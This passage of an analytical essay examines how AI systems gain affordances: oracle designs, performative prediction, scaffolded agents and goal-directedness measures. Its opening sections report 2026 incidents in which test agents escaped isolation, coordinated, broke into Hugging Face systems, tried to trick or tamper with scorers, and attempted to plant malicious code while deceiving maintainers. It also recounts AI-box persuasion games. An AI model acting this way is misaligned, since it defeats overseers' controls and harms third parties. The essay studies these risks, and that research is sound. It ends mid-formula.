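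In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes controls designed to isolate the models from the internet. In most of its tests, agents are also supposed to work separately. Instead, the agents got onto the internet, exchanged messages, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that was never intended for release did most of this.

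OpenAI's controls had also failed before the tests. Agents had reached the internet without permission during training in late May. In early July, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI's security team closed a route it knew about and rebuilt the affected service, but by 8 July agents had found another way out. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of the response did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating. This is good evidence that the designers of a large system don't know everything it allows, even just after repairing it.

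Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined the agents' behaviour, working at OpenAI for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents helped one another to cheat, and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures cover only 7 to 13 July.

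Judging by their written reasoning, the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Many already had an answer obtained by cheating, but believed the scorer would reject it unless it looked legitimate. OpenAI says that its version of the scorer made no such check and that the effort did not improve the agents' scores. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do, rather cautiously.

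The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident in the same month. It had set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and run it 122 times with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

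The counts for individual models, some of which follow by subtraction from the figures AISI gives, are very uneven:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The models in this table differ in training as well as ability, so it doesn't show how affordances vary with intelligence alone. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort. Nine runs out of 43 may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would have done such things unaided.

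The agents in AISI's tests used a connection that AISI had deliberately provided, but for purposes it had not foreseen. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents got round a barrier. Effective affordances exceeded granted ones in both cases, but the remedies differ. OpenAI needs stronger barriers, whereas AISI has to decide more carefully what access to give its agents. AISI now plans to require a justification for each evaluation that has internet access.

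AISI also says it had allowed open access because it judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. This is the most direct support in either case for the idea that a more capable system can do more with the same channel, but it is an explanation given after the event. A proper test would compare what older and newer models reach when given the same task in the same environment.

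### Intelligence with a task and intelligence alone

Every one of these systems had a task. AISI writes that the agent acted to complete the challenge it had been set, and OpenAI likewise traces much of the trouble to agents that would not give up. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents looked for other ways to act when the permitted ones didn't work, as one would expect if they were searching for ways to reach their goal.

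Some of AISI's prompts added to the pressure on the agents. In a number of runs, a mistake in the set-up led them to believe wrongly that they could only solve the challenge by going beyond its intended scope. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or use the open internet in other ways. These errors don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since they behaved similarly in some runs with the necessary instructions. AISI is also unsure when the agents realised they were dealing with the real world, and how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

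Training may have contributed as much as intelligence did. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the testing environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. The internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack but accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, according to Greenblatt. If the two are about equally intelligent, this difference suggests that the internal model was unusually persistent. The difference would be much weaker evidence of persistence if the internal model accounted for most of the runs.

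The agents also gained affordances from one another. After one agent designed a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. Their effective affordances had increased, although none of them had become more intelligent. When many agents can communicate, the most resourceful one may determine what all of them can do, so a designer who measures each agent separately will underestimate the group. Communication also changed some agents' goals, making it a goal in itself to find new ways to act. OpenAI reports that these agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the collective.

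The two incidents therefore support the claim that intelligence combined with a goal widens affordances. They can't show that intelligence does so alone, because neither involved a system without a goal. To test that, researchers could put a model that only predicts text, with the same knowledge of computer security, in the same environment and have a program run whatever commands it wrote. The model might well produce a damaging command by accident. But the agents at OpenAI worked for days, tried again after failures and built on earlier results, and it is hard to see why a system without a goal would keep doing that. This fits the hopeful version of the toy model better than the version in which intelligence widens affordances whatever the system's goals.

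Even so, intelligence alone does widen affordances in one sense. On Gibson's account, a lake affords swimming to a swimmer who is sitting on the shore and does not intend to get in. Similarly, a system that has learned to find flaws in software has gained an ability, even if it never has a reason to use it. If effective affordances are the actions a system *can* carry out, they may already have grown, and nobody would notice until somebody gave the system a goal.

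But on Gibson's account, swimming also requires a lake, so being able to swim adds nothing to what a person can do in a desert. Similarly, a system with the knowledge to attack a network can't do so if its only output is a percentage. Greater intelligence adds to what a system can do only as far as its output channel allows. The Scientist AI's inference machine returns only a probability, so anything that greater intelligence adds would come almost entirely through what people do with its answers.

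## Whether answers alone give a system influence

People act on answers, which is why Bengio and colleagues say that even a system in a sandbox has some affordances. They cite a 2002 experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who played an AI locked inside a computer. The guard was a volunteer who was sure that nothing could persuade him to release the AI. They talked by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay ten dollars if the guard didn't release him. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, report that people playing the AI in such games have succeeded surprisingly often. The games are weak evidence about real systems, because the guards had little to lose and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private. But they suggest that a guard's firm intention to refuse is not a reliable barrier.

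Locked-in syndrome, the paper's example of zero affordances, supports the same concession. After a stroke, the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could communicate only by blinking his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. Choosing one letter out of 26 conveys at most 4.7 bits of information, so the book required a great many choices and somebody willing to write them down. The affordances of a system that only answers questions likewise depend on how much it can say and on what its readers are prepared to do.

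### The debate about oracles

Researchers discussed such systems long before the Scientist AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) specify that an oracle does not act in the world "except by answering questions". The LessWrong entry *Oracle AI* leaves out this exception. The omission matters because the danger comes from the oracle's answers. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), an oracle can influence the world only through its user.

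*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the 2012 paper for the view that oracles may be safer than other kinds of advanced AI, whereas *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites it for the view that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle guarantees little. Both views can be right, since an oracle may be safer than an agent with internet access and still be dangerous.

Armstrong and O'Rourke ask what safety would require in the worst case. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it receives the highest possible reward if it escapes, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises reward will then give that answer, whatever the question. This conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, one of which is that the oracle has a goal that escape would serve, so the model applies only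 to systems that already have a goal.

One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedies is a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no. But safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Suppose that designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each, but the two halves might together form a message the designers would never have allowed. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want to settle each oracle's reward before asking the next question, and to make the reward depend on that answer alone.

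The Scientist AI's inference machine has a similar restriction. An answer given as a whole percentage conveys at most 6.7 bits, and without memory between queries the machine could hardly spread a long message over several answers. But these restrictions don't limit what a reader might do after a single answer, which could prompt an evacuation even if it conveyed only one bit.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what a system can achieve through conversation. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted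 with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers. Others were professional canvassers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with more than a thousand entrants, or debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group moved opinion compared with the control conversation. The figure for AI is calculated from its reported lead over the human groups.

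| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| AI systems | 6 models | about 12.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching made no statistically significant difference, and AI still led by 4.1 points in that study. In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

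All the AI persuaders had instructions to persuade. In the political experiments, the researchers told them to supply a lot of information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The results therefore show how much influence a system can have through text when somebody has given it the goal of persuading. They are not evidence that a system asked for a neutral answer would try to change anyone's mind.

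The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect, and neither AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about donating. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an operator who consults the same system every day or somebody who makes an irreversible decision within the hour.

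The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. The models had the same knowledge as before, but they had less influence because they could say less. Limiting a system's output channel can therefore reduce its effective affordances without reducing its intelligence. But the restriction removed only part of the AI's influence, since it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. Both versions could also write freely, which gave them far more scope than a system that only reports a number.

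The Scientist AI would sometimes give more than a number, because Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to ask for its reasons and then for the reasons behind those. Fornasiere and colleagues also accept that some of their generator's arguments may be misleading or self-serving, as long as the neutral estimator judges them. Human readers would be a poor substitute for the estimator. In the persuasion experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Explanations help people scrutinise an answer, but they also give the system much more scope to influence them, so the design depends heavily on the estimator remaining neutral.

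### Plans that people follow

A system can also influence the world by giving advice that people carry out. A critic of the Scientist AI imagines somebody asking it how to cure cancer. An accurate answer might include building an AI agent to work on the problem. If people follow that advice, a system that can only answer questions will have helped create one with many more affordances.

A defender of the proposal has replied that this does not make the oracle an agent. A powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to bring about a certain outcome. If it expected people to react differently, it would choose different outputs to reach the same outcome. An oracle's answers have to meet a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on how people will react. If people respond unexpectedly, the outcome changes and the oracle does nothing to steer it back.

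This reply gives a useful test, which is whether the system would change its answer if it expected its readers to behave differently. A railway timetable passes because it wouldn't change, although thousands of people arrange their day around it, while a salesman fails because he will try another argument if the first one doesn't work. The distinction holds up well for questions of fact.

It is less helpful when the question itself asks for a way of reaching a goal. Suppose that 90 per cent of the cancer research projects people might plausibly undertake are ordinary trials and 10 per cent involve building an autonomous AI agent. Suppose also that the trials succeed 10 per cent of the time and the agents 80 per cent. These figures are invented. Somebody now asks the system to assume that a project succeeded and to propose a plan in proportion to how likely it is to have been the one. Successful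 trials make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of all projects and successful agents 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the system will propose an agent with probability

0.08 / (0.09 + 0.08) ≈ 0.47.

The system has no preference for agents, and its answer is correct. The share of agents rose from 10 to 47 per cent because the question excluded every failed project. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that asking for action plans could introduce some agency, because choosing plans that are likely to succeed can resemble maximising a reward. A program that queried the system repeatedly and carried out each answer would add more agency.

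Users can protect themselves by asking another question before they act on an answer. If the system is honest and competent, someone who receives a plan to build an agent can ask how likely that agent is to escape human control, and decide not to build it. If the system were covertly pursuing a goal, the second answer would be no more trustworthy than the first.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to study cases where users can't be sure the system is honest. A chess player receives advice from an oracle that may secretly want the player to lose. The chance of this is high enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. The aim is to find out whether the player can still benefit by judging each suggestion on its merits. A player can see that a move loses the queen at once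 but may miss a trap that takes ten moves to work, so the oracle's influence would depend on how much further ahead it could see than the player. Miller and colleagues consider the oracle approach only moderately promising and expect it to work for a short time at best. Advice about cancer research is harder to check than chess advice in one respect, because a bad plan can't be replayed. But scientists can test a proposed drug on cells before giving it to anyone, which would expose many bad suggestions.

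### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can affect the world by making a forecast, even if it offers no plans and doesn't try to persuade anyone. If people hear that a bank is likely to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and machine-learning researchers call it performative prediction.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out the mathematics in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary machine learning, a model with settings θ tries to predict data from a distribution *D* that stays the same whatever the model predicts. In their framework, the distribution depends on the model people are using, so they write it as *D*(θ). The model's expected error once people use it is

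PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], where *z* comes from *D*(θ)

and ℓ measures the error on a single outcome *z*. Changing θ now does two things: it changes the predictions and it changes the world. Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of good model. A stable model is the best available predictor of the world that results from its own use, so retraining it on new data would leave it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error of all once its effects on the world are included.

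Suppose that a bank fails with probability 0.30 if the system announces a probability of failure below 0.5, and with probability 0.99 if the system announces 0.5 or more, because customers then panic. An announcement of either 0.30 or 0.99 would be correct, because the bank would then fail with the announced probability. The facts about the bank don't determine which to choose.

The usual measure of accuracy does favour one of them, however. Log loss is the log-likelihood score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The expected loss for each announcement is

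- for 0.30: −(0.30 ln 0.30 + 0.70 ln 0.70) ≈ 0.61 nats
- for 0.99: −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.06 nats.

A system rewarded for its accuracy after deployment would therefore do about ten times better by announcing that the bank will fail, because the announcement makes failure nearly certain, and a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than an uncertain one. The system doesn't have to want banks to fail. In a hundred such cases, announcing failure would cause about 69 additional failures.

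A system's predictions can have a large effect on the world even without this incentive. A system might be retrained on whatever happened last time, without taking account of its own influence. If it first announces 0.40, it will observe failures in 30 per cent of cases and settle on 0.30. If it first announces 0.60, it will observe failures in 99 per cent of cases and settle on 0.99. The difference comes entirely from where it happened to start. The system influences the world without steering towards anything, so performative prediction does not by itself give it a goal.

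Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that several predictions may each be correct if the system makes them, which would leave the system free to choose among them. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that every query has one correct probability. Some questions may also have no correct answer. Suppose the government rescues the bank whenever the announced probability of failure is at least 0.5, which reduces the true probability to 0.10, but that otherwise the bank fails with probability 0.80. Every announcement below 0.5 is then too low, and every announcement of 0.5 or more is too high. A system that valued accuracy above everything would do badly by that standard, but if it announced a high probability, the bank would be much less likely to fail. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about warnings, since someone who asks an oracle about future dangers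 wants predictions that help people avoid those dangers, even though the predictions then turn out to be false.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI will make systematic errors if it ignores the effects of its predictions, but may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling predictions if it takes those effects into account. Consequence invariance is meant to remove that incentive, but the system still needs a way to answer questions about the bank.

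### Asking what would happen if the answer were different

LawZero's main proposal is for trainers to ask what the probability of the bank failing would be if the system announced a particular number *q*, instead of just asking how likely the bank is to fail. They repeat the question for other values of *q*. In the original bank example, the correct reply is 0.30 for any *q* below 0.5 and 0.99 for any other *q*. Each question now has exactly one correct answer, so the system can't choose between several correct ones.

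The full set of replies is also more useful than a single forecast, because a regulator who saw it would learn that the bank is fairly sound but vulnerable to panic, and might decide to say nothing in public. But if the system has to publish one number, somebody or something still has to choose between 0.30 and 0.99. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the prediction that commits the least about the future. One natural reading is to choose the most uncertain of the self-consistent answers. For the bank, that would be 0.30, which also happens to lead to the better outcome.

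This is partly luck. Suppose another bank fails with probability 0.01 if the system announces less than 0.5 and with probability 0.50 otherwise. The self-consistent answers are 0.01 and 0.50. The least committal is 0.50, which makes failure fifty times as likely as the other answer would. A system that sought accuracy after deployment would choose the better outcome, because the bank is easier to predict when it is safe. The rule prevents the system from choosing a prediction for the sake of its effects, but it can't make those effects good without taking account of the consequences it is designed to ignore.

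Another approach is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle does this with real events. Occasionally, at random, the designers hide its answer from everyone, wait to see what happens and let an automatic system score the prediction. In all other cases, people read the answer but the oracle receives no reward. Its reward is therefore

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

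where *I* is 1 if the answer *o* stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* scores the answer against the true value *F*. Since only hidden answers count, the oracle earns the most by predicting what will happen when no one sees its prediction. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it never receives a reward when there are any.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction was hidden, each company made a fixed profit. When it was public, the company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly but remained wrong about the public ones. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6.

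The prediction's effect on profit matters as well as its error. A public prediction *x* comes true only if *x* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*x*, which gives *x* = 10.5. An oracle that announced 10.5 would have been exactly right, but it would have raised the company's profit by 4.5, compared with 1.8 for the inaccurate prediction. In this example, the oracle can make an accurate public prediction only by having a larger effect on the world.

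Bengio and colleagues propose putting the condition into the question, so that no real answers have to be hidden. The user asks how probable an event is, assuming that the system's output is deleted at once or has no effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* likewise confines the deletion to an imagined world used for planning. Imagining the deletion is more convenient, because Armstrong and O'Rourke's method can only train on questions whose outcomes are observed while the answers stay hidden. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for instance, the designers would have to test it even when nobody had read the oracle's advice. But imagined deletion doesn't provide the direct check against reality that the hidden cases do.

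Neither version prevents people from reacting once they read the answer. Suppose that rumours alone would make the original bank fail with probability 0.55. The system correctly reports 0.55 for a world in which nobody reads its answer. When people read it, they panic because the figure is above 0.5, and the probability rises to 0.99. The answer made failure much more likely, even though it was correct and the system had no incentive to cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system estimate whether revealing the answer might cause harm, and withholding the answer if so. That would help in this case, although customers who knew the policy might take silence about a bank as a bad sign.

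Critics object that such answers are less useful, because people consult a forecaster in order to act on the forecast. One critic adds that a world without the system's influence would also differ in how much electricity the system used and what work its staff did. Those differences will rarely matter. The objection about usefulness also matters little for much of science, since whether a molecule binds to a protein doesn't depend on anyone's prediction. It matters most for markets, elections and public health, where people react to forecasts and a system with many users could have a lot of influence.

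Checking the answers is a harder problem. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves say that ensuring accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals "remains an open problem". Anyone who announces 0.30 can see what happens next, but not what would have happened if they had announced 0.99. Trying both would mean deliberately frightening some banks' customers. The same difficulty arises when the Scientist AI is used as a guardrail. When it blocks an agent's action, nobody learns whether it estimated the harm correctly. If it wrongly allows an action, people discover the error only after the action has caused harm.

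## Whether a prompt or a surrounding program can supply the goal

An oracle that answers one question leaves people to decide what to do next. A program can take over that decision by querying the oracle, acting on the answer and repeating. If such a program can make a model without goals pursue one, a developer can't keep goals out of the system people end up using just by keeping them out of the model.

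### How the loop works

Suppose somebody wants to cut an office's electricity bill with a language model that has only learned to predict text. They write a scaffold that goes through four steps:

1. It writes the goal into the model's input, for instance as the opening of a log by an energy manager who has to reduce the bill. The latest meter readings follow.
2. The model predicts the next entry. People who write such logs usually describe sensible ways to save electricity, so the model predicts an entry about switching off the electric heaters at 7 p.m.
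3. The scaffold treats this entry as a command and switches off the heaters.
4. It adds the new readings to the log and returns to step 2.

The model's weights never change, and it only predicts text at each step. But if the first measure fails, the log records the failure, and the next entry will probably describe another attempt. The whole system keeps working towards a lower bill, as a system with that goal would.

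Bengio and colleagues accept that such a loop can make an untuned language model serve a goal, and that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent the same way, deliberately or inadvertently. The program would repeatedly query the AI for what an agent would do to reach the goal, then carry out the answer. Feeding new observations back in could also give the system situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own place in the world.

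The Scientist AI's inference machine returns only a probability, so the scaffold would have to list the possible actions and ask about each of them. What it asks makes a difference. Suppose that mechanics repairing a certain machine start with the fuse in 70 per cent of cases and with the motor in 30 per cent. Replacing the fuse works 40 per cent of the time and replacing the motor 60 per cent. These figures are invented. A scaffold that asks what a mechanic would do, and copies the answers in proportion, will succeed with probability

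0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46.

A scaffold that asks the model how likely each repair is to work, and always carries out the best one, will succeed with probability 0.60. This scaffold can do better than the mechanics, while the imitating scaffold is only as good as they are, because it combines the model's knowledge with its own rule of choosing the repair most likely to achieve the goal.

Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two restrictions might make a public version of the Scientist AI safe. Users could ask only about facts, and not about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD. These rules would stop the scaffold that imitates mechanics, but they would not obviously stop the one that asks whether a repair would work, since that is a question of fact. Another copy of the system would also reject questions likely to lead to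 serious harm, but it might have to recognise a dangerous loop from a series of questions that each look harmless.

The same paper says that the Scientist AI has no drive to settle uncertainty by experimenting, and "no channel through which a user could instill one". This may be true of the predictor, but a scaffold could query it for the experiment that would best distinguish between two theories, then have a laboratory robot perform that experiment. The combined system would then seek out new evidence, even though the predictor still had no drive to experiment.

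### A chess grader that becomes a player

One critic of the 2025 paper gives an example with an even simpler scaffold. A program receives a chess position and a possible move, and estimates the chance that the move will lead to a win. By the definitions of Bengio and his colleagues, this is a classifier without a goal. A few more lines of code turn it into a chess player by running it on every legal move and playing the one with the highest estimate. The critic concludes that nothing in the original program separates it from an agent, and that the only difference is whether somebody has labelled its outputs as moves. Likewise, one can always describe a language model as merely predicting the next word, so we learn little from this description about whether the model is safe.

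If the added code instead plays the move with the lowest grade, the system plays to lose, even though the grader is the same. The paper defines a goal as something that breaks the symmetry between two outcomes. Here the code does that, while the grader only estimates the chance of winning. So Bengio and colleagues are right that the grader has no goal, but the critic is right that this offers little protection, since any programmer could write the code that supplies one in a few minutes.

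The grader limits which goals people can add this easily. For example, it doesn't help someone who wants to win at bridge. A Scientist AI, by contrast, would answer questions about almost any subject, so a short program could direct it towards almost any goal. In this case, greater intelligence makes a goal easier to supply, but doesn't give the system one.

The example bears on a dispute among the paper's readers about whether the way people use a model can make it an agent. Some hold that only training matters, because what counts is what the system itself tries to do. Others reply that scaffolding matters too. One compares a scaffolded model to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules so well that his replies look fluent. Some philosophers have answered Searle that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even though the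 man does not. Similarly, a model and its scaffold might together form an agent even if neither is one alone.

Much of this dispute disappears once people say which system they mean, since the grader is not an agent but the player is, at least within chess. A practical question remains about whether it matters that somebody had to add a prompt or program to get an agent. A defender of the Scientist AI argues that it does. If developers train a system to raise a company's share price through years of rapid decisions, any competent system that results will almost certainly be an agent. If they instead score each answer directly, somebody might still use a scaffold to build an agent from the system, but people can choose not to.

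This is an advantage, but its value depends on who can add the loop. A single laboratory can decide never to add it. If 1,000 people have access and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of adding a dangerous loop, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access to the Scientist AI will need restriction and regulation. People might also add a loop without realising it. As another reader points out, the obvious way to use an oracle in robotics is to ask it what code the robot should run and then install that code.

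### Where the goal is

The goal in the office system could be in the weights, the prompt or the whole arrangement. We can test this by changing one part. If the prompt asks for a warmer office instead of a lower bill, the same weights will produce entries about turning the heaters on. The prompt therefore determines what the system works towards, but the system also needs the weights, which hold the knowledge of how people save electricity, and the scaffold, which carries out the actions and copies the goal into the input at every step. In the 2025 paper, a goal requires a persistent state that records it. The scaffold's stored text meets this requirement even if the model has no memory between steps.

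Several writers have described language models in ways that fit this picture. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that predicting a text well can involve inferring the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. The pseudonymous author janus, in the essay *Simulators* (2022), separates the model, which is a simulator, from the characters whose words it produces, and compares the simulator to the laws of physics and the characters to the things that obey them. Murray Shanahan and two co-authors proposed in *Nature* in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. In their example, a chatbot has to think of an object while the user asks yes-or-no questions. A person would choose the object at the start, but the chatbot may not have chosen one. If the user generates its final answer several times, it may name different objects, all consistent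 with its earlier replies.

On this view, a goal in the prompt belongs to the character, and a new prompt can produce a character with a different goal. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly explain that a text predictor often behaves like an agent by imitation, "because humans are agents". The view is only partly reassuring, because if a scaffold carries out a character's decisions, the effects are real whether or not the simulator shares the character's goal. The view fits untuned models best, since further training can give a model a character that stays much the same from one prompt to another.

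In a forum post on causality and agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues offer a test for whether a system acts for the sake of a result. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn to keep the grass green, and he would water it less if somebody replaced the grass with a kind that needed less water. They call this adaptation and consider it the most important feature of goal-directed agents. The office system could pass the same test. If electricity became cheap at night, the scaffold would add the new prices to the log, and the model would probably predict entries about moving consumption to the night. The model could not adjust without receiving the prices, so the loop is what adapts. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues also hold that agency is relative to the variables one chooses to describe, so whether the office contains an agent depends on whether the description includes the scaffold.

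An agent that can adapt won't necessarily persist. The post observes that AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, soon veered off course, and that more intelligence doesn't necessarily bring more coherence. OpenAI's agents kept going for days in July 2026, but their training had reinforced some of that behaviour, so they don't show that a loop alone is now enough for persistence.

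The goal may also leave temporary traces inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. It received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. Probes of its internal activity could recover a rough map showing its own position and the goal's, as well as plans several moves long. After the model reasoned in words, its activity held less of the map and the longer plan, and mainly represented the next move. The model built a representation of the goal that guided its actions, but inspecting its weights beforehand could not have revealed this particular goal, because the square's position came from the prompt.

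### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Three of the forum post's writers later worked on *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Dennett's view that goals help us predict behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a goal predicts the system's choices than chance does.

They illustrate it with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. To find out how goal-directed the mouse is towards cheese, they first work out how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave at every possible level of skill. At each level, they assume the most random behaviour that achieves that much success, so that the prediction builds in nothing except the goal. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name.) If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, this gives a chance of going to the cheese of

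*e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β),

where β stands for skill. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and at β = ln 3, or about 1.1, it finds the cheese 90 per cent of the time. They then choose the β that fits the real mouse best and compare the accuracy of its predictions with that of random guessing. For a choice between two options, where the system picks the preferred one with probability *p*, the score comes to

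*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

A mouse that finds the cheese 90 per cent of the time scores −0.33 + 0.69, or about 0.37 nats. At 80 per cent the score is 0.19, at 50 per cent it is 0, and a mouse that never misses scores 0.69. The scores add up over repeated choices. If a mouse goes to the cheese in nine of ten choices, that sequence is about 40 times as likely under the hypothesis that it is seeking cheese with 90 per cent success as it is under chance.

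Under this measure, a model's score can depend on its prompt. Suppose a frozen model (one whose weights no longer change) sets a room's heating to warm or cool. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Prompt | Chance of choosing warm | Score for the goal of warmth (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the room warm | 90% | 0.37 |
| No instruction | 50% | 0 |
| Keep the room cool | 10% | 0.37 |

The third score is as high as the first because the measure also counts reliably avoiding an outcome. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign.

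Suppose that half the prompts ask for warmth and half for coolness. The model chooses warm half the time, so a preference for either temperature predicts its choices no better than chance, and its score for any goal that concerns temperature alone is 0. But if the goal is for the temperature to match the instruction, the score is 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues likewise argue that a measure can fully capture the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions only if it includes the instruction. A developer who studied the model without its prompts could therefore sincerely report that it had no goal.

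The measure also ties goal-directedness to affordances. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any outcome it can't influence. The highest score for a single choice is the logarithm of the number of options, so it rises from 0.69 nats with two options to 2.08 with eight. By this definition, designers who take away a system's actions also reduce its goal-directedness. But taking away the actions wouldn't remove the system's preferences, and it could act on them again once somebody restored those actions.

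MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness only on small simulations in which an agent crosses a windy grid beside a cliff. The agent's score fell towards 0 as they made it choose randomly more often. The measure is harder to apply to a language model, because one has to choose which outcomes to measure. If the set of possible goals is flexible enough, any system that always responds in the same way is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in asking how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. This is a good reason to doubt that we learn much by attributing to a model the goal of predicting text. A low score doesn't prove much either, because the researchers may have overlooked the outcome that the system was pursuing.

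### How hard language models try

A system that tries hard and fails can also get a low score on that measure, since a mouse with no sense of smell might look everywhere and still find the cheese only half the time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal. The score is

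(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

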